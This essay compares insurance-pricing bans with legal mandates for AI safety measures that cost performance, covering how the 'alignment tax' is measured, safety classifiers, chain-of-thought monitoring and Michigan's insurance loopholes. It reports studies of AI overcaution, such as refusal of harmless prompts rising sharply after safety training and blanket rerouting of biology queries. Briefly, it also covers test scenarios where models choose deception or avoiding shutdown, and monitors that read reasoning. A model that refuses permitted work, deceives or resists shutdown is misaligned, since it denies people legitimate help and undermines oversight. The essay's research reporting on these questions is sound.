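# Mandating AI safety measures that cost performance: lessons from insurance regulation

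## How insurers price risk, and what it means for an AI developer to give up performance

Some measures that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model safer also make it weaker, slower or more expensive to run. A developer may prefer not to adopt such a measure, and a government may then mandate it by law. AI law is young, so there is little record yet of how firms behave under such mandates, but insurance regulation has a longer record. For decades, regulators have told insurers not to use certain facts about their customers, such as sex or state of health, even though those facts help predict who will claim. Some insurers complied, some found substitutes for the banned information, and some changed what they sold or left the market. Researchers have measured many of these responses.

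### How an insurer builds a price

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, its expenses and its target profit. Werner and Modlin call this balance the fundamental insurance equation in *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard textbook for trainee actuaries (the people who calculate insurance prices). Expected claims are hard to estimate because the insurer sells a policy before it knows what the claims will cost, and customers' likely claims vary widely.

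Insurers price risk by sorting customers into groups. A rating factor is a fact about the customer or the insured property that an insurer uses to set the price. For car insurance, the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding your Auto Insurance Rates* lists factors including age, gender, marital status, annual mileage, driving record, credit history, the type of car and where the owner keeps it. For each factor, the insurer multiplies a base price by a number, called a relativity, that depends on the customer's category. A training presentation by Guidewire Software (2018), a supplier to insurers, describes a common base rate that a series of relativities raises or lowers.

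BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, gives an example of how a premium is calculated. The base rate is $500. The insurer multiplies it by 1.10 and 1.15, the relativities for the customer's categories on two factors, to get $632.50. Discounts of 10 and 5 percent, perhaps for airbags and an anti-theft device, add up to 15 percent and reduce the price to $537.63. A flat $25 fee for expenses brings the premium to $562.63.

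Taking one factor out of such a formula changes what people pay even though nothing about their driving has changed. Hunstad (1995), in *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, written at the California Department of Insurance, gives an example with mileage. A hypothetical insurer uses a relativity of 0.50 for cars driven up to 5,000 miles a year, 0.75 up to 8,000, 1.00 up to 12,000, 1.20 up to 15,000 and 1.60 beyond that. A customer who drives 7,000 miles pays $58.50, and would pay $78.00 if the insurer ignored mileage. Another, with a much higher premium for other reasons, drives 14,000 miles and pays $641.25, and would pay $534.38 without the mileage factor. (A real insurer would then also have to reset its base rate, so that total premiums still covered total claims.)

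### What an insurer loses with a rating factor

Suppose that half of an insurer's customers cost it $400 a year each in claims and the other half $800, and ignore expenses and profit. If the insurer can tell the groups apart, it charges each its own cost. Otherwise it has to charge everybody $600, which is $200 more than the low-risk customers can expect to claim. Some of them keep their cover anyway because they dislike uncertainty enough to pay the extra, while others buy less cover or none. The high-risk customers pay $200 less than they can expect to claim, so they have reason to buy more.

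When high-risk and low-risk customers pay the same price, the high-risk customers tend to buy more cover and the low-risk customers less, which economists call adverse selection. If half of the low-risk group leaves, the average cost of the remaining customers rises from $600 to about $667. The insurer has to raise its price to match, and the higher price drives out more low-risk customers. In the extreme case, which insurers call a death spiral, this continues until only the most expensive customers remain or the product disappears.

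A rival that still uses the factor can do the same damage faster. It offers low-risk customers cover at $450, earns $50 on each and takes most of them. The first insurer keeps the high-risk customers, who pay $600 and cost $800. Customers only have to compare two quotes for this to happen, even if they don't know their own risk. This competition explains why insurers keep refining their categories, and why an insurer puts itself in danger if it gives up an accurate factor while its rivals keep using it.

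When a ban on a rating factor applies to every insurer in the market, no licensed rival may openly use that factor to attract low-risk customers. Customers can still choose to buy less cover, but the law often limits this too, since drivers in most places must carry some liability cover. A ban therefore poses the greatest risk to insurers where cover is voluntary and customers know things about themselves that the insurer may not ask about, as with life insurance and genetic tests.

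A universal ban also makes low-risk customers more profitable. In the example, each used to pay $400, exactly what they cost the insurer, and now pays $600. An insurer therefore gains if it can identify these customers another way. The simplest way is to use a proxy, a permitted variable that is correlated with the banned one and so has some of its predictive power.

### Why regulators ban accurate factors all the same

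A regulator can ban a rating factor while accepting that it predicts risk. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) reviews the grounds on which societies accept or reject a variable. People tend to tolerate a variable more the better it predicts, but other considerations can outweigh this. They more readily accept a surcharge for something they control, such as driving a fast car, than for race or sex at birth. They mind age less than other unchosen traits, perhaps because everyone passes through the ages with low premiums and the ages with high ones. Variables that identify a historically mistreated group meet more resistance, however well they predict.

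Some bans on pricing factors are meant to keep insurance from discouraging unrelated behaviour. Frees and Huang describe people who stay out of genetic research for fear that a result will leave them without life cover. American laws that stop insurers from pricing on whether someone is a victim of domestic violence have a similar purpose, since a victim who expects to lose insurance may not go to a doctor or the police. Privacy is another reason for bans, and it is becoming more important as insurers collect more data about each customer.

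Access to insurance also matters. Many countries treat health insurance as a social good that everyone should be able to get, whereas life insurance seems more like an ordinary purchase. Frees and Huang observe that insurers' employees tend to see insurance as a commodity and think it fair that each customer pays for their own risk, while consumer advocates see it as a social good and think it fair that the lucky help pay for the unlucky. Hunstad, following an earlier author, calls these principles equivalence and solidarity. Claims data cannot show which principle should apply. California voters made that choice for car insurance in 1988 by passing Proposition 103, which requires insurers to base premiums mainly on safety record, mileage and driving experience.

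A regulator that imposes this sort of ban deliberately accepts less accurate prices and some risk of adverse selection in return for something it values more.

### The alignment tax

Governments that regulate AI may have to make the same kind of trade-off. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the lost performance, extra computation or extra time that results from making a model safer. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what the people responsible for it want. The word "tax" can mislead, because no government collects it and, as the glossary of the online forum LessWrong points out, the loss need not be financial. A developer may bear it once, as extra months of development, or it may recur every time somebody uses the model, as extra computation.

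The same glossary describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, the safe version of a system is as good as the unsafe one, so no developer has a reason to release the unsafe one. If safety removes all of the performance, the developer must choose between an unsafe system and no system. A mandate matters between these extremes, where the safe version is worth having but the unsafe one is worth more to the firm.

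The idea of an "alignment tax" is slightly older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that making an advanced system safe takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out some shortcuts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities.) He claimed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a reckless one with the same ideas and computers, or two years more, whichever was less. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

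The talk, which Christiano posted that October (Christiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*), divided the possible responses into getting the tax paid and reducing it through research. For the first, the summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, mentions persuading individual developers to pay the tax and helping groups of them coordinate to pay it together. For the second, research could either advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align or make the existing kinds easier to align. Rohin Shah, commenting under Christiano's post, put part of strategy and policy work under the first response, as a way to improve the ability to pay. A mandate belongs there too. It does not directly reduce the tax, though a firm that must pay the tax every year has a good reason to look for ways to lower it.

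Researchers soon applied the phrase "alignment tax" to language models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found little or no tax on large models from the simple method they tried. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the phrase for the drop in scores on some standard tests after training on human preferences. A regulator should care about the size of the tax because, as Ouyang and colleagues noted, it encourages people to use models that are more capable but less aligned. Regulators don't need to mandate a safety measure that customers will pay extra for, and this training method was one. Human raters preferred a small model trained this way to a model without the training that had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers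 inside a model).

### Where the comparison holds

An insurer under a pricing ban and a developer under a safety mandate both give up something useful, largely for the benefit of other people. A developer may not do this voluntarily, even though unsafe products are bad for business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Extra safety training by the supplier would help every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.

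In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises spending on it, but a strict minimum cuts the supplier's profits and may drive it out of the market. Tsoy also reports that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single business customer, a weak rule made safety worse. That effect disappears under Tsoy's assumptions, which shows how much these theoretical results depend on the set-up. Extra safety training never makes the product less useful in Tsoy's model, yet the supplier can still underspend on it. A real alignment tax, where safety training reduces performance, would give the supplier more reason to underspend.

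A developer that weakens its model alone can lose customers to rivals with stronger products, much as an insurer that drops a rating factor alone can lose customers to its competitors. A mandate on all developers eases that pressure, as a market-wide ban does in insurance, but only where the law applies. Adverse selection has no close equivalent in AI. Customers who stay with a weakened model do not become more expensive to serve, so there is no reason to expect a death spiral.

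Insurers and AI developers also know more than their regulators. An insurer holds the claims records and can test any combination of variables on them. A developer holds the training data, the results of its internal tests and its unreleased models. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal*, the economist Roland Fryer argued that regulators cannot observe AI firms' true risks or daily conduct, and that current rules produce paperwork without revealing either. He added that after Illinois banned discriminatory AI in hiring, firms were scrapping hiring algorithms that had outperformed human judgment, because the law was vague enough to make them too risky to keep. Insurance regulators would recognise this pattern, although Fryer's piece is commentary and does not measure it.

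Private knowledge lets a company look for substitutes for what a rule removes. When Hunstad estimated the effect of removing age from one insurer's prices, the calculation kept "years licensed", which closely tracks age. A developer that must keep certain material out of its training text, a practice called data filtering, might try to restore the missing skill through later training or by letting the model look the material up. Evasion here means any response that keeps the lost performance and defeats the rule's purpose, whether or not it breaks the rule's wording. A developer that recovers general skill in chemistry without the dangerous part is therefore not evading the rule, and a regulator should welcome that result.

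### Where it fails

A ban on a rating factor mostly moves costs from some customers to others. Hunstad estimated how premiums for bodily injury cover would change at a large California insurer if it dropped gender, marital status and age together. Single men under 25 would pay 9 percent less on average and single women under 25 would pay 3 percent less. Married people under 25 would pay 11 percent more, and everybody else 1 percent more. A wider simulation of two ways to implement Proposition 103 used data from insurers that covered about 80 percent of the state's private car market. About 4 percent of customers would pay at least $100 more for six months of cover, about 4 percent would pay at least $100 less, and most would stay within $30 of their old premium. A ban also causes real losses beyond these transfers, and economists disagree about their size.

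An insurer that gets a proxy past the regulator overcharges some of its customers, but they can at least compare prices elsewhere. An unsafe AI model can injure people who never bought it and have no contract with anyone involved. These people can't avoid the risk by choosing another supplier, and the harm may barely reduce the developer's profits. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, so its finding that suppliers may underspend applies only to less severe harms.

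Insurers are also easier to regulate than AI developers. A car insurer needs a licence where it sells, and in the United States, according to Consumer Reports, it must charge the prices set by its public filings with the state. The magazine could therefore invent a driver, change one fact at a time and see what each company had to charge. An AI developer files no formula that would let an outsider work out what a model will do, and it can train the model in one country for use in another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with little oversight, but the article disputes the premise that safety rules slow developers down very much. Insurers have left markets often enough to provide some evidence of how readily firms leave.

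The most serious difference from insurance is how much harm a single lapse can do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in ordinary research and development, safety testing causes a delay or, at worst, the loss of the investment and some reputation, whereas for the most advanced AI it may determine whether the result is a valuable product or "systemic ruin". The paper also claims that leading developers already keep the alignment tax as low as they can, citing the closure of safety teams. That is weak evidence, since a company that closes a team may still spend on safety elsewhere, but the point about stakes does not depend on it. An insurance regulator who discovers an overcharge years later can order refunds, and can reasonably call a rule a success if most firms obey it most of the time. If a model could help somebody build a weapon, one firm's evasion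 might be enough to make the rule a failure.

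## Measuring what a safety measure costs before requiring it

Before mandating a safety measure, a regulator needs an estimate of its alignment tax. The usual method is to subtract one test score from another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that falls from 63 to 56 has a tax of 7 points. The result depends on which version of the model counts as "before", which tests are used and how safe the model must become, and different choices can turn a loss into a gain.

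### Choosing the baseline and the tests

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much performance reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, lose through safety training. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter chat model that other researchers had trained further on worked solutions to hard problems. That training had made it much better at maths and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then trained it for safety on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with suitable answers. They tried two sets of examples, the first from SafeChain, an existing collection whose answers contain long reasoning before a refusal. They built the second set, DirectRefusal, themselves, and each of its answers is one short stock thought followed by a flat refusal.

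The tests were AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
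| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain as well | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

After safety training with SafeChain, the model scored 7.09 points lower than the reasoning model it started from, but 15.55 points higher than the original chat model. With DirectRefusal, it scored 30.91 points below the reasoning model and 8.27 below the chat model. A rule that adds safety training to a finished reasoning model should use the reasoning model as the baseline, because that comparison isolates the effect of the training. A developer could use the chat model baseline to make it look as if a safety measure caused no performance loss.

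The measured performance loss also depends on the tests used. AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.33 points. SafeChain took the model from 12 correct answers to 9, and those three questions account for nearly half of the 7.09-point average loss. Another 30 questions could easily have given a different figure. Researchers often leave out this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI tests, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used tests that found high or very high saturation in 29. The best models score so similarly on a saturated test that small differences mean little, so a safety measure could do real damage to a leading model without the test showing it.

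Some researchers count a performance gain as a tax of zero. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and reports results for its own training method. The method moved average accuracy in maths, coding and general knowledge from 45.94% to 47.39% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.50% to 64.82% in one with 7 billion, and from 73.35% to 73.84% in one with 14 billion. The average tax across the three models is 0.23 points by this definition, while plain subtraction gives an average gain of 0.42 points. Both figures are close to zero, but a regulator should prefer plain subtraction because random variation alone would produce a positive average tax under the first definition.

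A measure's effect on performance also means little without knowing how much it improved safety. DirectRefusal lowered performance over four times as much as SafeChain did, but it nearly eliminated harmful answers, while SafeChain only halved them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) suggests fixing a safety target first and then measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it. If the target were at most 5% harmful answers, SafeChain as Huang and colleagues used it would fail, however little it lowered performance. A measure can even lower performance without improving safety. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

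### How researchers reduced the loss

Huang and colleagues noticed one cheap case. SafeChain cost only about 1 point on GPQA when they used it on a model derived from DeepSeek's R1, and a larger model of the same kind had produced SafeChain's reasoning in the first place. They guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written anyway. (Harmful answers also fell less in this case, from 50.7% to 42.1%.)

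Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would lose less accuracy in safety training if it first put the safety examples into its own words. They kept the original wording wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%. Rewriting therefore reduced the safety tax, the accuracy lost to safety training, from 39.3 points to 9.1. It also slightly reduced the share of safe answers, from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting helped much less with another set of examples, STAR-1, where accuracy after training was 40.7% with the original examples and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

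Other methods change the training step. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, and an adjustment that improves safety may damage reasoning. At each step, the SAVeR² method calculates *s*, the adjustment that would most improve safety, and *r*, the one that would most improve reasoning. If their inner product *s·r* is zero or positive, they don't conflict, and the method uses *s* unchanged. If the product is negative, the method replaces *s* with *s* − (*s·r* / *r·r*) *r*, which removes the part of *s* that would damage reasoning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a related method that removes from every safety adjustment any component along directions important to general skills. They note that this protects those skills only approximately, for small steps, and that conflict between adjustments is only one cause of the tax.

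Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a modest loss in performance with a simpler approach. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which was bad, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time and the specially trained one 9%. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The average score on seven common capability tests fell by at most 4 points. The researchers call this drop minimal, but it might matter to a developer that competes on test scores.

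It isn't clear whether the tax grows or shrinks as models get larger. Canale reviews earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced the skill of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved the results of models with 13 and 52 billion. In Canale's reanalysis of public data on small text classifiers, the computation needed to protect them against attacks grew as size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. That is a smaller share of a budget that grows with size. Canale does not claim that this holds for today's leading models. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 72 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is a 671-billion-parameter model whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.63% to 85.29% after Sun, Liu and colleagues trained it with their method.

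### Costs that do not show up as lost accuracy

In the SAVeR² results, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Further training on harmless examples brought this down to 22.33% but lowered safety by about 3 points. A regulator who looked only at the accuracy scores would have concluded that the method did not reduce performance, although customers would have found the model nearly unusable for some purposes.

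Training can make a model wrongly refuse more questions without making its answers less accurate. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. The fully instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of harmless ones. In OLMo-32B, one of these models, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over successive stages of training, while the answers it gave became no less accurate. Size did not predict which models refused too much. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals and the best accuracy on sensitive questions, which suggests that much of the excess refusal in other models is avoidable.

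Computing cost should also be measured separately, because a safeguard outside the model can be expensive even if it leaves the model's answers unchanged. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers, which are additional AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material, such as information about biological weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model but raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones.

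Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced this overhead. They first built a classifier that read questions and answers together, which was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute than the original system. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added probes, which are simple calculations on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. The finished system used over 40 times less compute than running the first classifier on all traffic.

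Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% and refusals of 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of use. Overhead is measured as a share of the main model's running cost, so the same safeguard has a lower percentage overhead on a more expensive model, and the 1% refers to traffic on Claude Opus 4. Most of the fall from the original system's 23.7% must still be real, since a 40-fold saving on a system that cost 50% more than the original would bring the overhead to about 0.9%.

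Some safety measures require a developer to give up a better way of building the product. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, and a monitor that reads it can catch misbehaviour that doesn't show in the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models whose initial training differed by up to a factor of a hundred in computation. At a given level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. But the smaller model needs more computation to reach that level, and the developer would get slightly better results by using the same computation on the larger model. OpenAI calls this loss the monitorability tax. It gives no single figure, and the size of the loss depends on how much readability the developer wants. OpenAI also left out the extra time users wait for a longer chain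 of thought, and trained each model only once.

Delay is harder to measure, because a developer can often avoid it by accepting a different drawback. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the company deliberately sent almost all biology queries to the weaker model, including many harmless ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85%, although professional work in fields such as virology and drug development still went to the weaker model. Anthropic also warns users in cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates.

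The average performance lost to routing is roughly the share of requests that go to the weaker model, multiplied by how much worse it handles them. If 5% of requests go to a model that scores 10 points lower on those questions, the average loss is half a point. No more than one in twenty early sessions involved a fallback, according to Xoomar's *95% of Claude Fable 5 Sessions Put AI Safety on Trial*, so the typical user probably lost very little. A biologist who had nearly every request rerouted would have lost almost the full 10 points in this example. Averages also hid large differences in Hunstad's estimates for car insurance, where most premiums barely changed and a few changed a lot. A regulator should therefore ask for the loss to the worst-affected users as well as the average.

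### Why a figure should not go into the statute

The published overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. A law passed in early 2025 that excused developers from any safeguard adding more than 10% to computing costs would have exempted the classifiers at first but required them a year later. A law that instead ordered developers to devote 20% of their computation to safeguards would have made them waste computation by 2026.

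The performance loss from safety measures can rise as well as fall. Fable 5 was better at biology than earlier models, and Anthropic responded with a much broader block than it later needed. The loss may jump like this whenever a new model brings a new danger, then shrink as engineers refine the safeguard. An estimate made at launch will tend to be too high for the following year, and one based on last year's model may be far too low for the next model.

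The statute could set out how to measure the tax and leave the number to an agency that can revise it. Every published figure should include the model, safeguard, safety level and date. A mandate should reduce the tax, but the agency can't count on it disappearing. After rewriting, Xie and colleagues' method still lowered performance by 9 points, and the best version of SAVeR² still refused over a fifth of harmless prompts.

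### When a mandate is worth its cost

A safeguard that places little burden on developers may not need a mandate. Anthropic adopted its classifiers without one, though Cunningham and colleagues say the overhead and refusals of the first version limited its practical use. A mandate helps most when the burden is large enough to deter firms but small compared with the harm the measure prevents. It can also help when the burden is small, if some developers would still skip the measure without one.

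Economists have a general objection to making firms ignore useful information. In 1986 Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow analysed an insurance market in which customers know their own risk and insurers do not. Insurers can offer a cheap policy with partial cover and an expensive one with full cover. High-risk customers choose full cover, and low-risk customers accept less cover than they would like in exchange for the lower price. If insurers may also use a variable correlated with risk, such as sex, they can give some low-risk customers better cover, but the group with higher claims may lose. Crocker and Snow showed that when the variable costs nothing to observe, the government could tax policies sold to one group and subsidise those sold to the other, so that nobody is worse off than under a ban and some people are better off. When the variable is costly to collect, allowing its use is no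 longer clearly better than a ban.

But governments seldom pay the compensation. Without it, allowing the variable makes some people richer and others poorer, and a ban may be the only protection the second group will get. Some objections are not about money. The public resistance to pricing on race that Frees and Huang describe would probably persist even if the people who paid more were compensated. And someone who has not yet taken a genetic test may want a ban to protect themselves in case the result is bad. Crocker and Snow show that a ban is a wasteful way to redistribute money when a tax and subsidy are available, but this doesn't settle whether people should have to pay more for something they can't help.

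This efficiency argument is weaker against an AI safety mandate. It concerns a market where all the gains and losses fall on the customers and insurers who trade with each other, but much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on outsiders. Users of the more capable model could in principle compensate those outsiders for the risk, but they don't, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody to compensate. The argument is stronger where the harm falls on paying customers who can see it and switch to another supplier, as with a chatbot that writes poor marketing copy.

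A falling tax can increase total risk in a model by Robert Trager and co-authors. Developers in the model compete on performance and divide their resources between performance and safety, and higher performance makes a system more dangerous for the same safety effort. When safety takes fewer resources, developers may put the freed resources into performance. In a made-up example, a developer keeps the chance of an accident at 2%, and an accident would do $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $2 million. If safety then becomes cheaper, the developer could keep the chance at 2% and use the savings to build a more powerful system, whose accidents would do $150 million of damage. The expected harm would rise to $3 million.

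This doesn't always happen. It depends on how hard developers compete and how much danger the added performance brings, and there is no reliable measure of either. But developers do use some of the benefit of better safeguards to improve performance. Anthropic used its more precise biology classifier to let Fable 5 answer more biology questions. That was the purpose of the improvement, and it may well have been the right decision. A regulator should not treat a falling tax as evidence of falling risk. If the safety target becomes stricter as models become more capable, developers have less room to use the saving for performance that adds risk.

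### Who should do the measuring

A developer facing a mandate has an interest in a high estimate of the performance loss, just as European insurers had an interest in forecasting steep price rises before the EU banned pricing by sex. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 7 or 31 points depending on which thousand examples they used, and both measurements were honest. A company that opposed a rule could therefore use the cruder method and report the result accurately. Once a safeguard is part of the product, the company's interest reverses, because customers like to hear that safety reduces performance by only 1%. Academic researchers have a milder version of the problem, since a new method looks better when compared with a poor one.

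An independent agency should therefore choose the tests and the safety target, then measure the smallest performance loss at which a known method reaches that target. This requires access to the model with and without the safeguard, which outside testers currently lack. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days. An agency would need a legal right to test the model without the safeguard and an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions.

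Shared tests would make the figures comparable. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report the same measure, and has added results for several of its older models. An agency could build on public tests like these, but it would have to keep some questions private, since developers can train on anything public.

An agency could do all of this work itself for small models. The safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiment took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so a contractor could try a dozen methods in a day. But Sun, Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 processors for their largest model. Measures that apply from the start of training, such as data filtering, are harder still to test, because somebody has to train a second model from scratch without the measure for comparison. Tice and colleagues' models were small, yet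 each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The developer will therefore have to do the training for the largest models, and the agency should at least require the developer to report which methods it tried and rejected.

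## Choosing what the rule controls: inputs, methods, results or incentives

A regulator who knows the alignment tax of a safety measure still has to decide what the law should control. The law could forbid a training technique or require a particular safeguard. It could require a certain test result and let the developer choose the method, or make the developer publish a safety plan and follow it. It could also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Insurance regulators have tried versions of most of these, with very different results.

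### A list of forbidden inputs

In 2019 Michigan had the most expensive car insurance in the United States. University of Michigan's *Despite cost dip, Michigan auto insurance still high with persistent racial disparities* (2021) reports that the average premium that year was $5,500 in the 37 postal areas where most residents were Black and $3,106 statewide. A reform passed in 2019 banned insurers from using seven factors to set premiums: sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, credit score and the customer's "postal zone". But the next subsection of the law, in Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956*, allows insurers to group risks by territory.

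Reporters from The Markup and Outlier Media later read more than 52,000 pages of price filings from the state's seven largest car insurers. The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) reports that insurers could legally get around every ban, at least in part. Several replaced postal codes with other maps. State Farm switched from Michigan's nearly one thousand postal codes to a grid of 176,688 squares. Allstate used a grid of 78,015 squares and calculated its new prices from the old postal-code prices to avoid sudden changes. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024), 84 percent of the places where Allstate's price jumped by at least 10 percent between neighbouring squares were along a postal-code boundary.

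The ban on credit scores changed nothing at these seven companies, because none had used credit scores. They used "insurance scores", which draw on much of the same financial history and remained legal. Five of the seven gave discounts to full-time students with good grades, which the ban on pricing by education still allowed. The law also left out motorcycles, and four of the companies priced motorcycle cover with factors they could no longer use for cars.

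The reporters had enough data to compare two insurers before and after the reform. At Allstate, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive fifth of territories rose from 67 to 69 percent, and the share of white residents from 19 to 28 percent. At Liberty Mutual, which switched to whole counties, the shares rose from 74 to 76 percent and from 26 to 41 percent. The racial gap narrowed only because the share of white residents living in expensive territories rose.

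Insurers objected that the reporters had ignored the cost of claims in each area. That is a fair answer to any suggestion that Detroit drivers paid more than their risk justified, but the ban was meant to reduce pricing by location whether or not location predicted claims. Premiums fell by almost 20 percent soon after the reform, but by about as much in Detroit as elsewhere, although a ban that worked should have helped Detroit most. Most of the saving came from another part of the law, which let drivers buy less medical cover. A state-commissioned study described in Bridge Michigan's *Did auto insurance overhaul help Michigan motorists* estimated that drivers were paying $357 a year less than they would have without the reform, mainly for this reason.

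Michigan's law also limits insurers to a list of approved factors, such as mileage and driving experience. But its last subsection lets an insurer add any factor that is consistent with the law's purposes and reflects expected losses or expenses. Almost anything that predicts claims meets the second condition, so the approved list restricts insurers little more than the list of bans does.

### A list of approved inputs

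California has a stricter approved list. Beyond the three main factors named in Proposition 103, car insurers may use only those that the state's insurance commissioner approves as substantially related to the risk of loss. Under the text on FindLaw, using any unapproved factor is unfair discrimination. California insurers therefore need approval before they use a new factor, whereas a Michigan regulator who objects to one has to find it and get it banned.

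*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that pricing by machine learning makes the California approach more necessary, because the software searches for any pattern that predicts claims, whether or not anyone can explain why the pattern exists. If a banned trait predicts claims and nothing else captures the same information directly, the software will find proxies for it, even if nobody at the company intends this. Banning the obvious proxies only makes it find less obvious ones.

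Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic tests. Its software might charge more to members of a Facebook group about testing for gene variants that raise the risk of cancer. If the regulator also bans the use of group membership, a combination of location, web browsing and shopping habits might identify the same people, and nobody looking at the list of inputs would recognise it as genetic information. A regulator can't list every such combination in advance, but it can check whether a proposed factor is a proxy for banned information, so they suggest allowing only factors that have passed this check.

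The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, controls inputs. Health insurers covered by its pricing rules may vary premiums only by the number of people insured, where they live, their age and whether they smoke.

Prince and Schwarcz admit that an approved list of variables has serious drawbacks. With so few variables, machine learning offers almost no advantage over older statistical methods, and an insurer that discovers a better predictor gains nothing until the regulator accepts it. Some health insurers' costs rose faster than their revenue, while others used advertising and benefit design instead of prices to attract healthy customers. Prince and Schwarcz also note that both laws cover insurance that is, or was meant to be, compulsory, which limits adverse selection. They conclude that an approved list is one of the most effective remedies but perhaps the least workable,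 because it changes so much.

The approved factors may also be less accurate than they look. Brewer (2019), in *Underwriting and Rating Tools Under Attack in State Legislatures*, makes the industry's case against such restrictions, arguing that drivers can clear accidents from their records by taking an easy course or hiring a lawyer, so insurers need other evidence of who drives safely. The article gives no figures, but a regulator who ranks driving records first should check how complete they are.

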